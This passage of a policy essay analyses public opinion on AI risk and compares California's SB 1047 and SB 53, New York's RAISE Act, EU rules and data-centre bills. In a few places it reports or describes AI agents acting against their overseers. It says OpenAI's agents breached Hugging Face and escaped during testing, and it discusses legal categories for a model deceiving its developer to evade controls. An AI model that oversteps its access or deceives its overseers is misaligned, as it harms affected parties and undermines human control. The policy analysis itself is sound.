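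Nearly all of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, while strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. In a national YouGov poll in July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same sentence. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, so the views of a Harvard audience can differ greatly from those of Harvard's students.

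Even so, the study is a reason not to judge the safety argument itself by the message tests alone. A campaign usually has a few seconds of a voter's attention, but it may get an hour with a legislator. ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians by talking about extinction, which is compatible with the same subject failing to persuade the public.

### Agreeing with a principle and backing a law

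Opinion polls show far more support for regulating AI than protests or petitions suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February and found that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. The institute campaigns for such principles. It also asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements, so the results depend partly on how attractive it made the alternative. Few people would say they were against human oversight, and a voter who supports it may never have considered whether oversight means requiring a licence to train a model.

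Survey questions are more informative when they mention a trade-off. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation. Majorities also supported government-guaranteed retraining and a levy on firms that replace staff with AI. Retraining and the levy address job loss and would not limit AI development. "Close regulation" is vague, and a legislator could satisfy many of these people with rules on hiring software or chatbots for children.

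Computing says the survey shows the consequences of AI companies promoting fear. A survey taken at one time can show that people are afraid of losing their jobs, but not that Altman or Amodei made them afraid. People may also have learned about the danger from an employer or from a friend who could not find work. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026), which appears to present the same research, reports that 30 percent of men but only 18 percent of women think AI is good for humanity. Men and women presumably heard much the same warnings, so the warnings alone cannot easily explain the gap.

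People who support rules on AI may care much more about other things. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, even though 57 percent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. A politician who looked only at those percentages would overestimate how much AI matters in elections.

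The polling on loss of control is less clear. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern has held steady at around 60 percent in various polls, while some campaigners cite Seismic's research as evidence that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Different questions can easily produce differences of this size, so a trend is convincing only if pollsters asked similar people the same question each time. All these polls predate Coxon's resignation, and they can't show whether fear of extinction has grown since September 2026.

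### From one concern to another

Campaigners who lead with everyday concerns hope to win stronger rules on frontier AI as well. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, its summary of the message test, concludes that action on everyday concerns can create demand for structural measures against AI's risks, but the test included no questions about such measures. The full paper does note that Google-style search data showed almost no interest in "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. But many of those searches probably came from people who wanted to protect children and may have wanted only a law on companion chatbots.

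In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) come closer to testing whether one concern affects another. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read nothing. Others read either that AI could use as much electricity as a country such as Ireland or the Netherlands, or that it could greatly reduce energy use in buildings. Half of each set of texts cited a scientist and half cited the news, but the source made almost no difference.

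Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each kind of message moved the average, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Question | After the negative message | After the positive message |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for the environment? | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Is AI good for humanity? | −10.5 | +1.8 (could be chance) |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | +5.4 | −4.2 (could be chance) |
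| Will you use chatbots more in future? | −9.3 | −0.6 (could be chance) |

The negative message changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for environmental rules, perhaps partly because support was already fairly high, at about 42 on the scale. The effect on support is also less certain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted an increase, so they used a statistical test for change in that direction only. With a test for change in either direction, the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

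A text about electricity also made people gloomier about what AI will do to humanity. This could mean that a specific worry turns into general distrust of AI. Similarly, Brodeur and colleagues found that the positive message, which was about efficient buildings, made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. They suggest that people group very different technologies under the label "AI".

The result about humanity has a simpler explanation. The negative text described AI's electricity use as a serious challenge for efforts against climate change, and climate change harms people. Participants may have reasoned from electricity use to human harm without becoming more afraid of a rogue system. The study included questions about environmental rules but not about AI safety rules, so it can't show whether someone who worries about electricity becomes more likely to support testing frontier models.

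A broad campaign might also turn AI into a party-political issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not divided voters more. They conclude that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Safety advocates who rely on one party's anger at technology companies run that risk, even if the anger brings in supporters at first.

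A better test of carry-over would randomly assign people to read about water, jobs, extinction or something unrelated to AI. Everyone would then answer questions about the same three bills: one making data centres disclose their water use, one paying for retraining, and one requiring tests of frontier models before release. The researchers would first ask about each bill separately, then ask which one people would choose if only one could pass.

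Reading about water could, for example, raise support for the testing bill from 60 to 65 percent but reduce the share who would choose it over the other two from 30 to 20 percent. Futerman would then be right that the concerns can reinforce each other, and Leicht would be right to fear that new recruits would give up the safety rules first in a negotiation. The researchers could also tell half the participants that the water bill had already passed and see whether they still wanted the testing bill. That would test Masley's fear that a victory over data centres would make a law on frontier models seem unnecessary.

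## Which concerns the enacted and proposed laws address

Politicians usually address fears of a rogue superintelligence and of higher electricity bills in separate measures. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on frontier AI in December 2025 and paused the construction of large data centres seven months later. Most state AI laws and bills concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception rather than catastrophe, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

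### Three bills on frontier models

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and signed its milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Until then, SB 53 is the only one of the three in force.

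The table is based on the text of each measure, taken from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amending bill published by the New York State Senate.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train a model, or spend over $10 million modifying one | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model has a connection to New York |
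| What counts as a catastrophe | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or something as grave | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | The same |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, and file a disclosure statement |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
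| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a danger as catastrophic only if it arises in one of three ways. The model may give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may act without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

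Both laws set a threshold of $1 billion in damage, far below the scale of the disasters that the safety argument relies on. A developer with $400 billion in assets could pay that 400 times over, so the laws cover accidents that an ordinary lawsuit could deal with. A low threshold is sensible for laws that mainly require disclosure, since a warning system that responded only to irreparable disasters would help nobody.

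The requirement of a single incident excludes most everyday concerns. Ten million people could lose their jobs to software that works as intended without the losses counting as a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment would not count either, because it involves no single incident. Copying books for training doesn't count because the developer does the copying, and a data centre draining a town's wells doesn't count because it doesn't involve a model evading control.

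None of the three measures sets rules on copyright or water, and they address jobs only marginally. Both California bills included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and SB 53 gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body designing it. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Neither provision helps people who lose work to AI, such as a graphic designer whose clients have switched to an image generator.

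### How both states ended up with disclosure

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest models even though "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous (Michigan Public, 2024). That objection can't explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, because SB 53 uses the same training threshold and reserves most of its duties for big companies. He also worried about burdening the state's leading AI firms, and the two bills do differ in the burden they place on those firms.

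How much SB 1047 and SB 53 differ is open to argument. Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards the bill required mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. SB 53 requires much the same. But SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who could train such a model, which is a rule on infrastructure with a safety purpose.

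New York's law changed in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Hochul complained that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law has no such prohibition. It also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

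A $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power could have brought a $100 million penalty, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Neither law specifies how safe a model has to be. A report by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on an earlier draft of SB 53 said that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. Since a company breaks the law by failing to follow its own framework, ambitious promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. The prospect of public embarrassment may still discourage vague promises, because rivals, journalists and customers can compare the frameworks.

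In New York, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement. This makes the statement a little like a licence, but it covers owners, addresses and contacts, not whether the model is safe. The state can add reporting requirements later, and it charges developers the cost of running the office that oversees them. That charge partly answers Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluators, although the office employs officials and does not place evaluators inside the companies.

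### Would a company have to report the summer's breach?

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. New York uses the same four categories.

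OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they breached Hugging Face, so the company probably would not have had to report the breach as a critical safety incident under either law, unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach fits that definition much better.

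California would still learn something about such behaviour, because large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, and explain in their frameworks how they manage that risk. These duties apply before release, so the law also covers development. But the state keeps the summaries confidential, and the public will get only anonymised annual reports on incidents, starting in 2027.

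SB 53 also leaves later legislators to update its definition of a frontier model as the technology changes. A state department must recommend changes every year, but it cannot make them. Under SB 1047, an agency would have updated the computing threshold itself.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers copyright and safety in separate chapters. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every company that provides a general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few that provide the most advanced ones.

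Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates xAI's statement to 31 July 2025. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the AI Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were over-reach.

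ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that xAI still has to meet the EU AI Act's obligations on copyright and transparency, and must show in another way that it does. That can involve more paperwork and closer scrutiny. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused, saying the code could harm innovation in Europe.

The separate chapters let a company accept the safety terms while disputing the copyright terms. If xAI had been required to sign the whole code or none of it, it might have signed nothing, as Meta did. It might also have accepted the copyright chapter to get the legal convenience of the code, in which case the separation lost writers and artists xAI's signature on the copyright terms. Meta's refusal shows that a company may reject a safety chapter even when it is offered on its own.

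The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that the Commission could begin enforcing them in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those already on the market. The code of practice is voluntary.

### A distinction that works against safety rules

In spring 2026 the White House proposed that Congress pre-empt some state AI laws. The Senate had removed a broader ban on such laws from a budget bill in July 2025. Andrew Ng, who supports the proposal, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that states would still control their own zoning, enforce general consumer protection laws and decide how their governments use AI, but could not limit AI development.

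This divides the subject in almost the same way as the safety argument, but with the opposite result. People who object to a data centre could still ask the county to refuse it. Someone cheated by a chatbot company could still rely on state consumer law. Illustrators would lose little, because copyright is already a federal matter. But people who fear a catastrophe want rules on development, which are the rules states would have to give up.

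SB 53 might survive in part, since a court could decide that making a developer publish its safety framework does not limit development. A state version of Amodei's proposals clearly would not survive, because it would include the power to stop a training run. SB 53 also includes a clause under which it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable case for leaving AI safety to the federal government. A data centre affects the town it is in, but a dangerous model threatens people in every state, and a company can't easily train a different model for each one. California used similar reasoning in SB 53, which overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But California replaced those local rules with its own. If Congress stopped the states from limiting development and passed no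 safety law, only federal officials using older powers could limit it.

### Early access to new models

In June 2026, a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step towards a greater role for government and asked for further steps.

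Government actions soon cast doubt on whether the arrangement was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

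This supports Butterick's claim that existing law gives the government more power over AI companies than it usually uses, but it also shows why a new law might be better. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour. Amodei's November principles would give officials the same power to block a model but make them follow a defined process.

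Thirty days' access before release would also come too late for a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

### The Speaker and the power bill

Congress has moved faster on electricity than on safety. On Sunday 13 September, five days after Coxon resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson told two television programmes that he opposed a moratorium and that AI companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). He wanted the companies' heads to meet the president. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, also rejected a moratorium that day but wanted the federal government to play "a much bigger role".

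Johnson's colleagues were about to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns who pays when a data centre needs new power lines or a substation. The bill had cleared its committee 52 to 0. Saunders notes that Congress also had an antitrust bill that AI companies had asked for, but it was not getting a vote that week.

The House passed a bill to shield ratepayers from data center costs on 16 September by 417 votes to 3 (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). The next day, Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, cited analysts at ClearView Energy Partners who thought the Senate was unlikely to pass the bill before the November elections.

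Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) describes the bill as ensuring that companies building large data centres, not families, are responsible for the electricity and upgrades they need. The bill does less than that. Saunders sets out how it would work:

1. It applies to new electricity agreements for computing sites that need at least 100 megawatts.
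2. State regulators, and utilities that no state regulates, must consider a standard under which the customer pays the full extra cost of serving its site. This includes equipment left useless if the customer cancels, and the customer has to provide financial guarantees before construction starts.
3. They have one year to begin and two years to reach a decision, with reasons in writing.
4. They may reject the standard.

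Under the bill, a state would not have to do anything if it had already adopted a similar standard, held a proceeding on one or voted on one in its legislature. This would probably exempt many of the states with the most data centres. In other states, the data-centre company would pay households' share of an upgrade, but only if the regulator adopted the standard. ClearView expected the bill mainly to reinforce a change states were already making.

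The vote therefore shows that almost nobody in the House wanted to oppose lower bills seven weeks before an election. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that both of the bill's main sponsors were in competitive races. The vote doesn't show that the House was willing to impose a cost on the industry.

Johnson's position is defensible because regulators have divided the cost of power lines among customers for a century, while nobody has an agreed standard for a safe frontier model. But the bill on power costs lets officials act without an agreed standard by requiring them to hold hearings and publish their reasons. Congress could have asked a federal agency to do the same for frontier safety.

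New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres by 102 votes to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate (O'Donnell Solutions, *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary*, 2026). Governor Hochul decided to act on her own instead (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026), and issued an executive order on 14 July. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* describes the resulting pause as the first of its kind in any state. On 2 September, curbs on data centres were still among the bills awaiting her decision (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026).

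Governor Hochul cited utility bills, water and noise to justify her pause on data centre construction (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Within eight months, she had weakened a law on catastrophic risk and, for separate reasons, restricted construction. This fits Masley's fear that politicians will find data centres the easier target, but Hochul dealt with the safety law first, so the pause did not replace it.

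### Separate bills and combined bills

| Measure | Concern | Activity regulated | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Catastrophic risk | Training, release and large computing clusters | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| AB 2013, California | Copyright | Disclosure of training data | Signed, September 2024 |
| EU code of practice | Copyright, safety and transparency, in separate chapters | Developing and supplying general-purpose models | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
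| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risk | Disclosure by frontier developers | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophic risk | Disclosure by frontier developers | Signed, December 2025; in force January 2027 |
| White House pre-emption proposal | Conflicting state laws | State limits on AI development | Proposed, spring 2026 |
| Data Center Moratorium Act, Congress | Extinction, jobs, electricity bills and others | Construction | Proposed, March 2026 |
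| Executive order on early access | Catastrophic risk and national security | Release of new models | Issued, June 2026 |
| New York data-centre pause | Electricity bills, water and noise | Construction | Ordered for one year, July 2026 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act, Congress | Electricity bills | Who pays for grid upgrades | Passed the House, September 2026 |

Bills that address a single concern seem more likely to be enacted. California and New York have enacted three such bills, while Senator Sanders's data-centre moratorium, which combines several concerns, has not become law.

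The Sanders bill's failure to become law is very weak evidence that combining concerns affects a bill's chances. The four single-concern state bills whose outcomes are settled are SB 1047, AB 2013, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Of these four and the Sanders bill, three became law and two did not. If combining concerns made no difference, the Sanders bill would still have had a 40 percent chance of being one of the two that did not.

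More importantly, Sanders's proposed freeze differs from the others because it would stop construction across the country and needed the votes of a Republican Congress. New York's bill called for a moratorium of only a year and went through a legislature that Democrats control. A national freeze justified only by electricity bills might have done no better than Sanders's.

The two California safety bills make a better comparison. Both addressed the same danger, went to the same governor and included plans for CalCompute. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state punish a company for releasing a dangerous model, but signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. The RAISE Act also became law only after Hochul had secured a weaker version. How much a bill demands of developers therefore seems to matter more to whether it becomes law than how many concerns it covers, although Newsom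 had also received an expert report on frontier AI by the time he signed SB 53. Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency bills that Anthropic helped to pass, which would fit this pattern.

Researchers could test this properly using the more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, about 12 percent of which passed. They would record how many concerns each bill covered and how strict it was, then compare passage rates. If 12 percent of single-concern bills and 6 percent of combined bills passed, researchers would need roughly 350 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because legislators might add popular measures to a safety bill that was already in trouble. That would make combining concerns look more harmful to a bill's chances than it was.
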